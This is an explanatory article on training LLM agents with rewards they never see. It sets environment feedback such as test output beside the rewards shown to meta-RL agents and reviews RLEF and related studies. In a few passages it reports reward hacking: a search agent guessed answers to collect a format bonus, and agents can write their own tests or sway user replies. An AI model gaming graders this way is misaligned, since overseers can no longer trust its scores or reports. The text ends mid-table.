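# Environment feedback as a stand-in for reward in the training of LLM agents

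## Where the reward goes in meta-RL and in LLM agent training

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program, called an agent, by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers now use RL to train large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, to carry out long tasks with tools, such as fixing a bug in a code repository or researching a question on the web. The agent receives text as it works, such as error messages, search results and lists of passing and failing tests. The score used to train it usually comes from a check that runs after it has finished, and the agent never reads that score. In meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), an older line of research, agents usually receive their past scores as input and use them to work out what a new task requires. Test results and error messages may or may not serve the same purpose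 for an LLM agent.

At each step an agent receives an observation, or data about its surroundings, and picks an action. The policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into a probability for each possible action. In current systems the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. An episode is one run from a starting situation to an end, and the reward is a number that scores what happened. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a factor between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) writes the standard policy as π(a|s), which depends only on the current state s, so the reward is part of the objective but not an input to the policy.

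### The two loops of meta-RL

Beck and colleagues use the example of a robot cook that has to work in a stranger's home, where the pots are in a different cupboard and learning from scratch would be slow and possibly dangerous. If the robot trains in a single kitchen, it learns only that kitchen. Meta-RL trains it across many kitchens, so it learns how to adapt to a new one.

Learning happens at two speeds. The outer loop is the ordinary training algorithm, which changes the weights slowly over many tasks. The inner loop is the agent's adaptation within one task, which takes place in its memory. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the outer loop as training the weights to implement an inner-loop learning algorithm, which runs in the network's activations and keeps learning after the weights are frozen.

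Tasks in meta-RL can differ in what earns reward, and the agent is not told which task it faces, so the inner loop needs something to learn from. Beck and colleagues therefore treat meta-RL as a partially observable problem, meaning that part of the situation is hidden from the agent, in this case including the reward rule. In their formulation, the agent observes the current state, the previous action and the previous reward. They note that observations in partially observable problems outside meta-RL do not normally include the reward. Including it is a design choice, and Alver and Precup (2021) write in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* that an observation may or may not contain the reward.

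### RL², step by step

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) introduced versions of the standard design in November 2016. The name RL² now covers both versions. The policy is a recurrent neural network. The agent's memory is the network's hidden state, a list of numbers carried from each step to the next.

Training begins by drawing a task at random, say a maze with a particular layout and a target in a particular place. The agent gets several episodes in that same maze, and Duan and colleagues call the whole series a trial. At every step the network receives four things: the latest observation, the action it last took, the reward that followed, and a termination flag, which is 1 if the episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore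 via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, write this compactly:

xₜ = [oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, dₜ₋₁]
[aₜ, hₜ₊₁] = L(hₜ, xₜ)

Here L is the network, h the hidden state and d the termination flag. From its input and its old hidden state the network computes a new hidden state and an action. When an episode ends, the agent goes back to a starting position but keeps its hidden state, so a target it found in the first episode can guide it in the second. Only at the end of the trial does the memory reset. The outer loop then adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over the whole trial, which makes it worthwhile to spend the first episode exploring. (Wang and colleagues use "episode" for what Duan and colleagues call a trial, and their network has no termination flag among its inputs.)

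A small example from Alver and Precup shows what the reward input is for. One of two levers always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and which is which changes from trial to trial. The agent gets ten pulls per trial. It can only guess on the first, but the reward from that pull shows which lever is better, so the trained agent chooses correctly from then on and averages 9.5 out of 10. An agent that could not see the reward would learn nothing from its first pull and would average 5. Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test on their own lever-pulling tasks, known as bandit problems. When they removed the reward from the network's input and left every other input in place, performance fell to chance.

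The learned inner loop performs fairly well when it has access to the reward. On problems with 5 levers and 10 pulls, Duan and colleagues measured an average total reward of 6.7, matching the best hand-designed method they tried. On their hardest setting, with 50 levers and 500 pulls, it averaged 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index, which has an optimality guarantee.

Wang and colleagues state that the reward in RL² goes both to the network as an input and to the algorithm that tunes the network's weights. Stadie and colleagues separated these two uses in a variant called E-RL². During some episodes, set aside for exploration, the network received its rewards as usual, but the training algorithm counted them as zero. The network could therefore use those rewards as information without being trained on them. On a gridworld whose rules change with every task, E-RL² had the best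 final score of the methods they compared, while plain RL² tended to find one goal square and stop exploring. LLM agents are in the opposite position, because they are trained on a reward they do not see.

### One training episode of a coding agent

The grader is whatever computes the score used in training, such as a set of tests, an answer checker, or a second model that judges the work. The reward is that score, which the training algorithm uses to change the model's weights. An outcome reward is a single reward for the result of an attempt, given at its end. Environment feedback is the text the agent receives while it works. An LLM reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its context is all the text it can draw on when it picks the next token.

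Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter open model to fix real bugs from public code repositories. Their paper, *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), gives enough detail to follow one episode from start to finish.

1. **Prompt.** The description of a bug, taken from GitHub, enters the context. The agent has a private copy of the repository in a sandbox.
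2. **Edit.** The model writes a command, perhaps with some reasoning before it. These tokens enter the context too.
3. **Test run.** The model may write a command that runs some tests. The sandbox executes it and returns the printed output, any error messages and an exit code, a number with which a program reports success or failure. All of this enters the context.
4. **Repetition.** Steps 2 and 3 recur, often dozens of times, and each new command depends on the whole history.
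5. **Submission.** The model issues a submit command, which ends the episode. Nothing enters the context after this.
6. **Grading.** A validation test suite runs on the final code. The result is 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails, less a penalty if the agent took too many steps. This number goes to the training algorithm only.
7. **Weight update.** The algorithm compares ten attempts at the same bug and changes the weights.

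The comparison in the last step turns each reward R into an advantage, a measure of how much better an attempt did than its siblings:

A = (R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + δ)

where δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose three of the ten attempts pass and none is long enough for a penalty. The mean is 0.3, so a passing attempt gets an advantage of about 1.5 and a failing one about −0.65. The algorithm applies that single value to every token the model wrote in the attempt, a wasted command halfway through included. If all ten pass or all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing. With this procedure, after a round of imitation on its own successful attempts, the model went from solving 11% of the problems in a standard benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, to 39%.

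The difference from RL² is visible in the notation. Wang and colleagues define the history on which their agent acts as x₀, a₀, r₀, and so on up to the current observation. Golubev and colleagues define it as o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, up to oₜ, with no reward term.

Other recent systems also keep the reward separate from what the agent sees. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a training recipe from Amazon in which the system uploads the test files to the sandbox only after the coding agent's episode ends. *MCP-Universe RL* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from Salesforce that runs a hidden test suite inside the same container that the agent has just edited. Hidden tests are those that only the grader runs. Visible tests are those whose results the agent can see as it works, whether they came with the repository or the agent wrote them. Passing the visible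 tests is a success proxy, meaning that it correlates with the hidden reward, but the code can pass all of them and still earn a reward of 0.

The grader can also be something other than a test suite. The Amazon recipe grades its general tool-use agent by checking the final state of a database, for instance whether a playlist the user requested now exists. For its search agent, a second language model compares the answer with a reference and gives a score between 0 and 1. In these settings the environment feedback is a tool's reply or a web page, which may be much weaker evidence of the score than a test report is.

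The training algorithm does not treat feedback as something the model did. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) states formally that observation tokens "enter the context but receive no probability". In practice, engineers attach a mask to the record of each episode, with a 1 for each token the model produced and a 0 for each token from a tool, and only the tokens marked 1 count in the update. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, warns that without the mask the model would learn to predict a search engine's output as if it were the model's own choice. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains agents to query databases, adds that the masked text must stay readable because later steps depend on it. In Luo and colleagues' framework, the training algorithm therefore receives the token record, the mask and one reward per attempt.

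RL with a mask trains a coding agent to write commands that did well given the test results already in its context, but does not directly train it to forecast test results. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) adds a supervised stage before RL that trains on the observation tokens as well as the actions. After RL, an agent trained this way is about as decisive at the start of a command as one trained on actions alone, but its choices stay more varied later in the command, where arguments, flags and file paths usually appear.

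### Trained on reward without seeing it

Here, an agent sees a quantity if the quantity is part of its input. A model can therefore be trained on reward without seeing it, as the coding agent above is. Sam Ringer makes this point in *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong that describes reward as a means of selecting weights. Ringer replaces the common picture of a dog that sits because it wants a biscuit with one of breeding. If a breeder asks a hundred dogs to sit and breeds from those that do, eventually there is a dog that sits, though no dog ever had a biscuit.

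The search agent in the Amazon recipe learned to exploit a reward that never appeared in its context. Chang and colleagues at first included a small bonus for putting the final answer in the required format. The policy learned to collect the bonus by guessing without searching, so they removed it. The agent did not need to see the bonus, because attempts that earned it scored higher than others in their group, and the update made such attempts more common.

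Ringer then infers that a model will not learn to pursue reward as a goal, since it never sees any. This claim is stronger than the mechanics support, because an LLM can use the wording of a task or the tests in front of it to form an expectation about a score it has never read. The claim also does not apply to RL², where reward is an input at every step.

Besides being hidden from the agent, the reward in the coding episode is computed after the last action, so adding it to the context would not affect any action. An RL² agent can use a reward that arrives at the end of an episode because its memory lasts into the next episode of the same task. Some LLM researchers have begun to train agents in a similar way. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trains an agent over several episodes of a task instead of one, and the agent adapts in context from one episode to the next.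 *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) applies meta-RL to reasoning, on the grounds that a model facing a new prompt is uncertain about the reward function. Most agent training, however, still works like the coding episode.

| | RL² agent | LLM coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the task is | Not stated; the agent must find out | Stated in the prompt, often incompletely |
| Its own past actions | In the input | In the context |
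| Effects of those actions | Next observation | Printed output, errors, exit codes |
| Reward | In the input after every step, and used in training | Used in training only |
| How long memory lasts | All episodes of one task | One episode |

An RL² agent receives its reward as an input while it can still change course, and that reward is normally the same number that training maximises. A test report in an LLM agent's context also arrives in time for the agent to change course, but it is not that number. This raises two questions. Does training lead an LLM agent to use visible feedback as an RL² agent uses reward, as evidence about what will score well that guides its next action? And what does the agent do when the feedback and the hidden reward disagree?

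## Feedback as evidence about a hidden score

Midway through an episode, a coding agent has to use the task description and the feedback so far to estimate what the hidden tests check and whether its current code would pass them. Meta-RL researchers treat this kind of problem as partially observable, and the standard theory specifies exactly when a signal other than the reward can help.

The theory works with a belief state, a probability distribution over the facts the agent cannot see, given everything it has observed. Write z for one possible set of hidden facts, b(z) for its probability and R for the reward. At the last decision of an episode, the best action is

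a* = argmaxₐ Σ_z b(z) E[R | z, a]

In words, the agent weights each action's expected reward under each possibility by the probability of that possibility, then picks the action with the highest total. Earlier decisions are more complicated, because an action such as running a test can also help by improving the belief that later actions rely on. The formula only requires the agent to predict the reward, so the agent can act well without ever observing it, as long as other observations keep its belief accurate.

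Alver and Precup write out how the belief changes when an agent takes action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r:

b′(s′) = η Σₛ P(s, a, s′) O(a, s′, o) P(r | s, a, s′) b(s)

Here s and s′ are possible hidden situations before and after the action a. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that a leads from s to s′, O(a, s′, o) is the probability of the observation o, and P(r | s, a, s′) is the probability of the reward r. The constant η makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If the agent does not see its reward, only the reward term drops out. A failing test still shifts the belief, through the observation term, towards situations in which that failure was likely.

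A signal has value only if it changes the agent's belief about the hidden score enough to change the best action. If a coding agent would submit the same patch whether a test passed or failed, running the test doesn't help it, however well the result predicts the score.

Trained networks do not carry out this calculation explicitly, but their memory may serve the same purpose. Alver and Precup tested this on RL² by comparing it with another agent, RL¹. They wiped RL¹'s memory between episodes and, from the second episode on, told it which task it faced. If RL² carries a belief about the task from one episode to the next, the two agents should perform alike, and they did, on the lever task and in a corridor with a goal at one end or the other. Each experiment had only two possible tasks, and matching behaviour does not show how the network stores the belief.

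### Two pulls of a lever

A small example shows how much a substitute for the reward can help. One of two levers gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the other does so with probability 0.1. The agent does not know which is which, and it gets two pulls. The first pull is a guess, and if the agent learns nothing from it, the second is also a guess, with an expected reward of 0.5.

Now suppose the agent sees its reward. If the first pull is rewarded, the probability that the agent has found the better lever rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so it should stay. If not, the probability falls to 0.1, so it should switch. Either way, its second pull is on the better lever with probability 0.9, and the expected reward from that pull is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

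In the next case, the agent can't see the reward and sees only a lamp. The lamp should light when a pull is rewarded and stay dark otherwise, but it is wrong 20% of the time. The better lever lights it with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the worse lever with probability 0.26. An agent that stays when the lamp lights and switches when it doesn't will be on the better lever 74% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1 = 0.692 per pull.

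| What the agent sees after the first pull | Chance that the second pull is on the better lever | Expected payoff of the second pull |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A lamp that matches the reward 80% of the time | 0.74 | 0.692 |
| The reward | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| The name of the better lever | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The lamp provides 60% of what the reward would have added. A lamp that matched the reward half the time would add nothing, but one that was always wrong would be worth as much as the reward, because the agent could assume the opposite of what it showed. In the last row, a message that names the better lever is worth more than the reward, because a single payoff is only noisy evidence about which lever is better. The usual picture of feedback as a poor copy of reward doesn't account for this case.

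Whether the agent should use feedback also depends on what it already knows. Suppose it has good reason to be 80% confident that a particular lever is the better one. Pulling that lever twice gives a payoff of 0.74 on the second pull, while following the lamp still gives 0.692, so the agent should ignore the lamp. Showing it the reward would still help, raising the payoff to 0.82. Similarly, an LLM agent that starts with a strong and accurate expectation about how to fix a bug may be right to disregard a flaky test.

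Training could produce this ideal behaviour from a policy that initially stays or switches at random. After the lamp lights, attempts that stay earn 0.692 on the second pull on average, and attempts that switch earn 0.308. The training algorithm has access to those rewards, although the policy does not, and it makes staying more likely after a lit lamp. After an unlit lamp the two averages are reversed, so it makes switching more likely. A hidden reward in the outer loop is therefore enough to teach the policy to use a success proxy, provided that the proxy is part of the input and correlates with the reward across the training tasks, and that the policy tries both responses often enough for the difference to show.

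We cannot tell from the payoffs whether the agent has learned to treat the lamp as evidence about the hidden score or as a goal in itself. The better lever is also more likely to light the lamp, so an agent that aimed to light the lamp for its own sake would make exactly the same pulls.

### Meta-RL without reward at test time

Meta-RL researchers have studied this arrangement in robots. Beck and colleagues use the term "meta-RL with unsupervised meta-testing" for cases where the reward is available during training but not when the trained agent meets a new task. In their example, the maker of a robot cook computes the reward from sensors in a few laboratory kitchens, which detect scratched counters, water damage and broken furniture. Installing these sensors in every customer's home would cost too much, so the robot has to adapt there without reward. Many methods remove reward from the inner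 loop. Beck and colleagues write that the inner loop "may learn to maximize reward by maximizing its correlates", and that a design like RL² needs no special changes as long as its other inputs correlate with reward.

No-Reward Meta Learning, or NoRML, shows how this can work in practice. Yang, Caluwaerts and colleagues (2019), in *NoRML*, started from MAML, a method that adapts by changing the policy's weights. MAML looks for initial weights from which one update on a little data from the new task gives a good policy. That update normally needs the reward, because it multiplies the direction that makes each action more likely by the action's advantage, which here means how much better it did than expected. NoRML puts a small neural network in place of the advantage:

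θᵢ = θ + α Σ A_ψ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here θ is the starting weights, θᵢ the weights adapted to task i, and α the step size. The network A_ψ receives the state, the action and the next state, but not the reward. The outer loop trains A_ψ using the real reward that the policy earns after the update. NoRML also learns a fixed offset, which it adds to the weights during adaptation so that the policy can explore widely beforehand and act more consistently afterwards.

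In the simplest test, a point had to move right to reach a target, but an unknown rotation changed the direction of every move. One move and its result reveal the rotation, so the agent can find out what has changed without a reward. The trained A_ψ gave its highest values to moves towards the target. When Yang and colleagues made the reward uninformative, a constant −1 per step until the point reached the target, MAML's performance fell sharply, while NoRML still learned much the same A_ψ.

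Two harder tests gave similar results. On a pole-balancing task whose angle sensor could be off by up to 10 degrees, NoRML and MAML both reached the maximum score of 500, but NoRML got there faster. On a simulated running robot whose hip controls might be swapped, NoRML learned faster and ended with a higher return. It adapted reasonably well from one trial run, while MAML needed at least five to do about as well. In these comparisons, NoRML adapted without the rewards that MAML used.

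Yang and colleagues stress that the output of A_ψ can differ greatly from the true advantage, because A_ψ is trained to produce useful updates, not to predict the score. Its output should therefore not be read as a measurement of the hidden reward. An LLM agent could likewise make good use of test results without estimating its reward.

NoRML also adapts by changing weights, whereas an LLM agent adapts in its context. *Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names two robot-learning methods, CaDM and RMA, that adapt more like an LLM agent, since they adjust within an episode and without reward.

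A larger gap is that the agent never had to infer the goal, which stayed the same in all three NoRML tests while only the dynamics changed. Beck and colleagues make this a condition of the whole setting. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a task by two hidden parameters, one for the dynamics and one for the reward function. Observed movement can be excellent evidence about the dynamics. In the paper's experiments, a simulated humanoid had to copy recorded motions under varying wind and gravity, and a module that inferred those conditions from experience cut the error in joint positions from 132.7 to 121.5. An agent trained and tested without the variation had an error of 117.2. But if some tasks rewarded running forwards and others running backwards, the movements alone would not show which task the robot was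 in.

LLM agents face both kinds of uncertainty. A coding agent has to learn how an unfamiliar repository behaves, and NoRML's results suggest it could do this well without reward. It also has to work out what the grader requires when the prompt doesn't specify it. Test results can help with this in a way that a robot's joint angles cannot, because people write tests to specify what the code should do.

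### How feedback compares with a shown reward

Environment feedback differs from explicit reward observation in its fidelity, timing, richness and uniformity, and in how much control the agent has over it. In explicit reward observation, the agent receives the reward itself and can act on it.

Fidelity is how well the signal predicts the reward. A shown reward is exact, while feedback can be strong evidence in one direction and weak in the other. Suppose 30% of a coding agent's drafts would pass the hidden tests, all of those compile, and half of the failing drafts compile too. A compiler error then reduces the chance of success to zero, but a clean build raises it only to 0.30/0.65, or 46%. Passing visible tests is usually better evidence than a clean build, though results on visible and hidden tests can differ, and researchers have measured by how much.

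Timing often favours feedback. An outcome reward comes too late to help in the episode it scores, just as the payoff of the second pull cannot improve the second pull. The fair comparison is between feedback and rewards that arrive while there is still something to decide: rewards for earlier steps, or for earlier attempts at the same task. In Alver and Precup's corridor, reaching the goal paid 10 and ended the episode, so the reward could help only in the next one, when the agent walked straight to the goal. They also explain RL²'s poor results with sparse rewards in this way, since without an immediate reward the agent has little with which to update its belief about the task. A coding agent may read dozens of error messages before its single reward is computed. (Models that receive scores from earlier attempts are a separate case, with experiments of their own.)

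The clearest advantage of text feedback is that it can carry more information than a reward. From a reward of 0, an agent learns only that something is wrong, while an error message can include the line and the missing argument. If a program depends on ten independent yes-or-no choices and the agent sees only pass or fail, it may need 1,024 attempts to find the right combination. If each report lists the wrong choices, two attempts are enough. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) formalizes this idea with a measure of how much a given kind of feedback speeds up learning, and shows that learning from informative feedback can be exponentially faster than learning from reward. But the measure can overstate how hard a problem is. In one of the paper's examples it is infinite, even though the feedback reveals the best action and the learner succeeds in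 one step.

A reward is always one number in the same place in the input, and higher is always better, so a rule that RL² learns in one maze carries over to the next. Feedback varies in format from tool to tool, and the same feedback can mean opposite things in different tasks. A failing test is usually a bad sign, but it is progress when the task is to write a test that reproduces a bug. A network trained from scratch would have to learn these formats and meanings through reward. A language model has already read many error messages and can use the prompt to interpret them, which probably removes much of the disadvantage of using feedback instead of reward.

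A coding agent has control over its feedback that an RL² agent lacks. It decides whether to run tests and which ones to run, and it often writes them itself. In RL², the environment delivers a reward after every step, and the agent can change that reward only by acting differently in the task.

| | Fidelity | Timing | Richness | Uniformity | Agent's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shown to an RL² agent | Exact | After each step; may be zero until an attempt ends | One number | Same format and meaning in every task | None over whether it appears |
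| Test results | Good where visible and hidden tests overlap | Whenever the agent runs them | Which cases failed, often with expected and actual values | Pass and fail are common to most; details vary by framework | High: can choose, write and edit tests |
| Compiler errors | An error is strong evidence of failure; a clean build is weak evidence of success | At each build | Location and type of fault | Varies by language | Moderate: chooses when to build and can suppress some checks |
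| Tool outputs | From strong (a database record) to slight (a web page) | After each call | Often detailed about the world, with little about the score | Low | Chooses the tool and the query, usually not the reply |
| User replies | Depends on how closely the grader follows the user's wishes | When the user answers, which may be never | Can state outright what is wrong or wanted | Low; "fine" may mean approval or impatience | Can ask, and can sway the answer by how it presents the work |

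### When seeing the reward is an action

In active reinforcement learning, a branch of RL theory, an agent can choose whether to observe its reward, but incurs a query cost when it does (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020, *Active Reinforcement Learning*). Suppose the query cost is 0.2 in the two-lever example. Seeing the reward of the first pull adds 0.32 to the expected payoff of the second, so it is worth the query cost. Seeing the lamp adds only 0.192, which is less than the query cost. Krueger and colleagues report that the long-term value of reward information is intractable to compute even for lever problems, and they use rules of thumb instead.

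Querying the reward is most useful where the answer could change the agent's choice. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) illustrates this with two small mazes that differ in where the path divides. If the agent has only one possible move until a late fork, it should query the reward only at the fork. If the fork comes at the start, every later reward affects which branch the agent should take, so it should query them all. By the same reasoning, a coding agent should run a slow test suite before choosing between two designs, and skip it when only one design is possible.

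*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen et al., 2024) gives a more general account. A Markov decision process is the standard model of RL, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The paper adds a monitor, a separate process that determines what the agent sees of its reward. The agent may see a number or a blank, and its actions can affect which. Its objective is still to maximize the sum of all rewards, including those it doesn't see. If a household robot spills water while its owner is out, the spill still counts against it, even though nobody scolds it. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) similarly argues that the task doesn't change when a supervisor leaves the room, because the supervisor would still have given the same rewards.

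An agent can go wrong by treating an unobserved reward as a reward of zero. Parisi and colleagues give an example with three locations in which such an agent settles into a loop that carries penalties, because it can avoid seeing them by not asking for monitoring. A coding agent could make a similar mistake by leaving a module untested and taking the absence of failures as a good sign, although the hidden tests may cover that module.

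Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, compared three ways of handling steps on which the reward is hidden. Their simulated robot received a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant and -1 for overwatering, and it could reveal its reward on any step for a penalty of 0.2. The first version learned to predict the reward from the steps on which it had revealed it, and used those predictions on all other steps. It soon stopped revealing the reward and approached the best possible policy. The second version counted hidden rewards as zero and kept revealing the reward at every step, because watering appeared to earn nothing otherwise. The third version discarded the steps with hidden rewards and ended up revealing the reward only when it watered.

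The successful robot had internalised its reward, and *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes the ideal outcome in similar terms. In the paper's corridor example, an agent can press a button that makes rewards visible, but pressing it carries a penalty. The best policy is to walk past the button and take the larger of two coins, receiving its reward without seeing it. But the agent has to press the button at some point to learn this. An agent that assumes the best about anything unobserved will never press it, and will keep taking the nearer, smaller coin.

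Mohammedalamen and Bowling found that agents trained to predict unseen reward sometimes relied on their predictions in situations where the predictions did not hold, and behaved badly as a result. To address this, they trained several reward predictors and had the agent choose actions that do well under the most pessimistic one, which makes the agent cautious where their predictions differ.

These results do not transfer directly to LLM agents, because in a monitored process the agent that acts is also the one that learns from the reward. If the monitor never shows the reward, no agent could learn the best policy from what it sees, and Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues call such a problem hopeless. A coding agent also never sees its reward during an episode, but it can still improve because the training algorithm receives the reward.

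The guarantees in this literature also assume a truthful monitor, one that shows either the real reward or a blank. Environment feedback falls between the two. It is often right, but the agent can sometimes write it itself. An agent that used feedback purely as evidence would gain nothing by doing so. A test that passes whatever the code does is like a lamp that is always lit. It doesn't change the agent's belief, so the second pull is again worth 0.5.

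## How training teaches an agent to use feedback

The lamp example shows that a hidden reward could in principle teach a policy to use a visible signal. An early clear case in a language model is *RLEF* (October 2024), in which Gehring, Zheng and colleagues trained two of Meta's open Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, to solve competitive programming problems over several attempts. The reward depended partly on hidden tests. The researchers also ran controls in which they changed or removed the feedback, which gives better evidence of whether the models used the feedback than a rising score alone would.

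### The loop in RLEF

In each episode, the model writes a Python program to solve a problem from CodeContests, a public collection. The training system runs the program on the problem's visible tests (most problems in the evaluation sets have only one or a few). If the program fails, the system adds a report to the dialogue with the failing input, the expected output and the actual output, or else a stack trace or a note that the program ran out of time or memory. The model then tries again with its earlier programs and their reports in context. The episode ends when a program passes every visible test or after the third attempt.

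The hidden tests run only after that. The reward is +1 if the final program passes every visible and hidden test, and −1 if it fails any. A response without valid code receives a penalty of 0.2, and another penalty grows as the model diverges from the original Llama.

The weight updates use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which needs a second network to predict the remaining reward. The advantage of a response is the reward that followed it minus this prediction. Suppose the second network predicts −0.4 after a timeout report. Ignoring the small penalties, the advantage is 1.4 if the model's next program passes everything, and −0.6 if it is the last attempt and fails. Because the prediction takes the report into account, PPO reinforces responses that did better than expected given that report.

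In one published dialogue, the trained 70-billion-parameter model had to write a program to find the largest remainder obtainable by dividing one number in a range by another. Its first program printed 13 instead of the expected 12. Its second tried every divisor in turn and ran out of time. Its third used a short formula and passed all the visible and hidden tests.

### Results and controls

Training with feedback raised the share of test problems solved from 10.5% to 16.0% for the smaller model and from 27.5% to 40.1% for the larger one. The table compares this with models that had no RL and models that practised on single attempts. In every case, the model can write up to three programs per problem, either independently or in a dialogue with feedback.

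| Training | 8B, independent | 8B, with feedback | 70B, independent | 70B, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 11.6 | 10.5 | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| RL on single attempts | 9.9 | 10.9 | 27.3 | 32.9 |
| RL with feedback (RLEF) | 9.5 | 16.0 | 30.3 | 40.1 |

Before training, feedback barely helped the models, which often resubmitted the same program even though the feedback identified the error. After RLEF, they solved far more problems in a dialogue than with independent attempts. However, training on single attempts also raised the larger model's score with feedback, to 32.9%, so some of its improvement did not depend on training with feedback.

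RLEF did not reliably make the smaller model better at solving problems on the first try. On the test problems, its score with independent attempts fell from 11.6% to 9.5%, so its whole gain there depends on feedback. On the validation problems, the same score rose from 9.4% to 16.2%, close to the 17.2% it reached with feedback. Gehring and colleagues used the validation problems to choose which version of the model to keep, which may explain part of the difference.

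Gehring and colleagues tested whether the trained models used the content of the reports by replacing each one with a report about a wrong program for an unrelated problem. The models then repaired far fewer errors, and the drop grew with the number of attempts allowed. However, the chance that at least one of ten runs would succeed fell only slightly, because the models still tried a variety of programs. This control removes the details of the error, but the models can still infer that their program failed, because even an irrelevant report appears only after a failure.

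Another control removed feedback from training. The smaller model always wrote three programs, with only a request to try again between attempts, and the reward stayed the same. It reached 10.9% on the test problems, barely above its starting score. But this run also dropped the rule that an episode stops once the visible tests pass, so the model could replace a correct program with a wrong one. The gap between 10.9% and 16.0% therefore reflects both changes. The random-feedback control kept the stopping rule, so it is cleaner evidence that the content of feedback matters.

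The smaller model did not learn the same skill by imitation. Gehring and colleagues fine-tuned it on over 300,000 dialogues in which the larger model had reached a correct program, and it scored 10.0%. The skill learned through RLEF also carried over to feedback in a different format. On HumanEval+, a set of simpler programming problems, the smaller model's score with feedback rose from 63.9% to 69.5%, so it had not merely memorized how to react to one kind of message.

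### What the training objective rewards

An LLM agent can also learn to disregard feedback. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, write the usual objective for several attempts as

J(π) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{H−1}]

where r₀ is the reward for the first attempt and H is the number of attempts. Nothing in this formula mentions feedback. It would still make sense if every message were meaningless, and the policy might then learn to ignore them. Feedback matters to training only insofar as it helps the policy earn more reward.

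RL on single attempts gives a model no practice at revising its answers and can make it worse at doing so. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way on mathematics, then gave it five tries per problem. In about 70% of the cases where all five tries failed, the model gave the same wrong answer every time. They attribute this to RL concentrating probability on a few answers. For example, if a model ignores feedback and gives its most likely answer 90% of the time, two tries will match at least 81% of the time.

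The remedy was to train over several turns and add only "try again" after a wrong answer. On a 3-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of problems solved within five tries from 79.7% to 88.5%. Peak performance was over 8% higher with the message than with a blank turn, and the exact wording made little difference. Since a correct answer ends the episode, the message is nearly the same as showing the model a reward of 0.

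Training over several turns raises the question of which attempt deserves the credit. If a first program fails but its error report leads to a fix, a simple method gives both programs the same final reward. Ekbote, Lingam and colleagues (2025), in *MURPHY*, instead sample several follow-ups to each failed program and pass the best result back to it:

credit = max(own score, best credit among its follow-ups)

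A program that passes 20% of the tests scores 0.2, but its credit rises to 1 if one of its follow-ups passes every test. With this rule, models scored up to 6.2 percentage points higher after three attempts than with the best alternative method. One model scored 52.2% with this rule and 41.9% with an averaging rule. The first rule credits a program whenever a fix follows, whether or not the feedback made the fix possible, so the gain is weaker evidence that models use feedback than RLEF's test with random reports.

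Rewarding eventual success can also make an agent too dependent on feedback. *MusaCoder* (2026), which trains a model to write programs for graphics chips, warns that such a reward would favour weak first drafts followed by heavy reliance on the test system. Each extra round of compiling and testing also takes time. *MusaCoder* therefore bases the reward mainly on the first attempt, with later attempts as a supplement.

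Song and colleagues found that ordinary RL over two turns improved the second answer but barely changed the first, so an agent can learn to use feedback without learning to answer better in its absence. To make the model do well without a critique, they trained it to produce its revised answer directly from the original question. The advantage of a revised answer is its reward minus the average reward of the first answers. If all the revised answers are right and half the first ones were, each revised answer gets an advantage of 0.5, whereas comparing revised answers only with one another would give zero.

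### When feedback is wrong, redundant or ignored

RLEF's visible tests came with the problems and were mostly reliable. An agent repairing a real repository often has to write its own tests, so a misunderstanding of the bug can end up in both the fix and the test. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to write a test from the bug report and another to repair the code, and the repair agent cannot edit the test. In one case, the test showed that the initial fix had overlooked the empty list, and the repair agent corrected it by changing a single condition.

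They then kept the repair agent fixed and varied who wrote the tests:

| Source of the visible test | Bugs fixed, by the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| No test | 61.2% |
| The untrained test agent | 57.3% |
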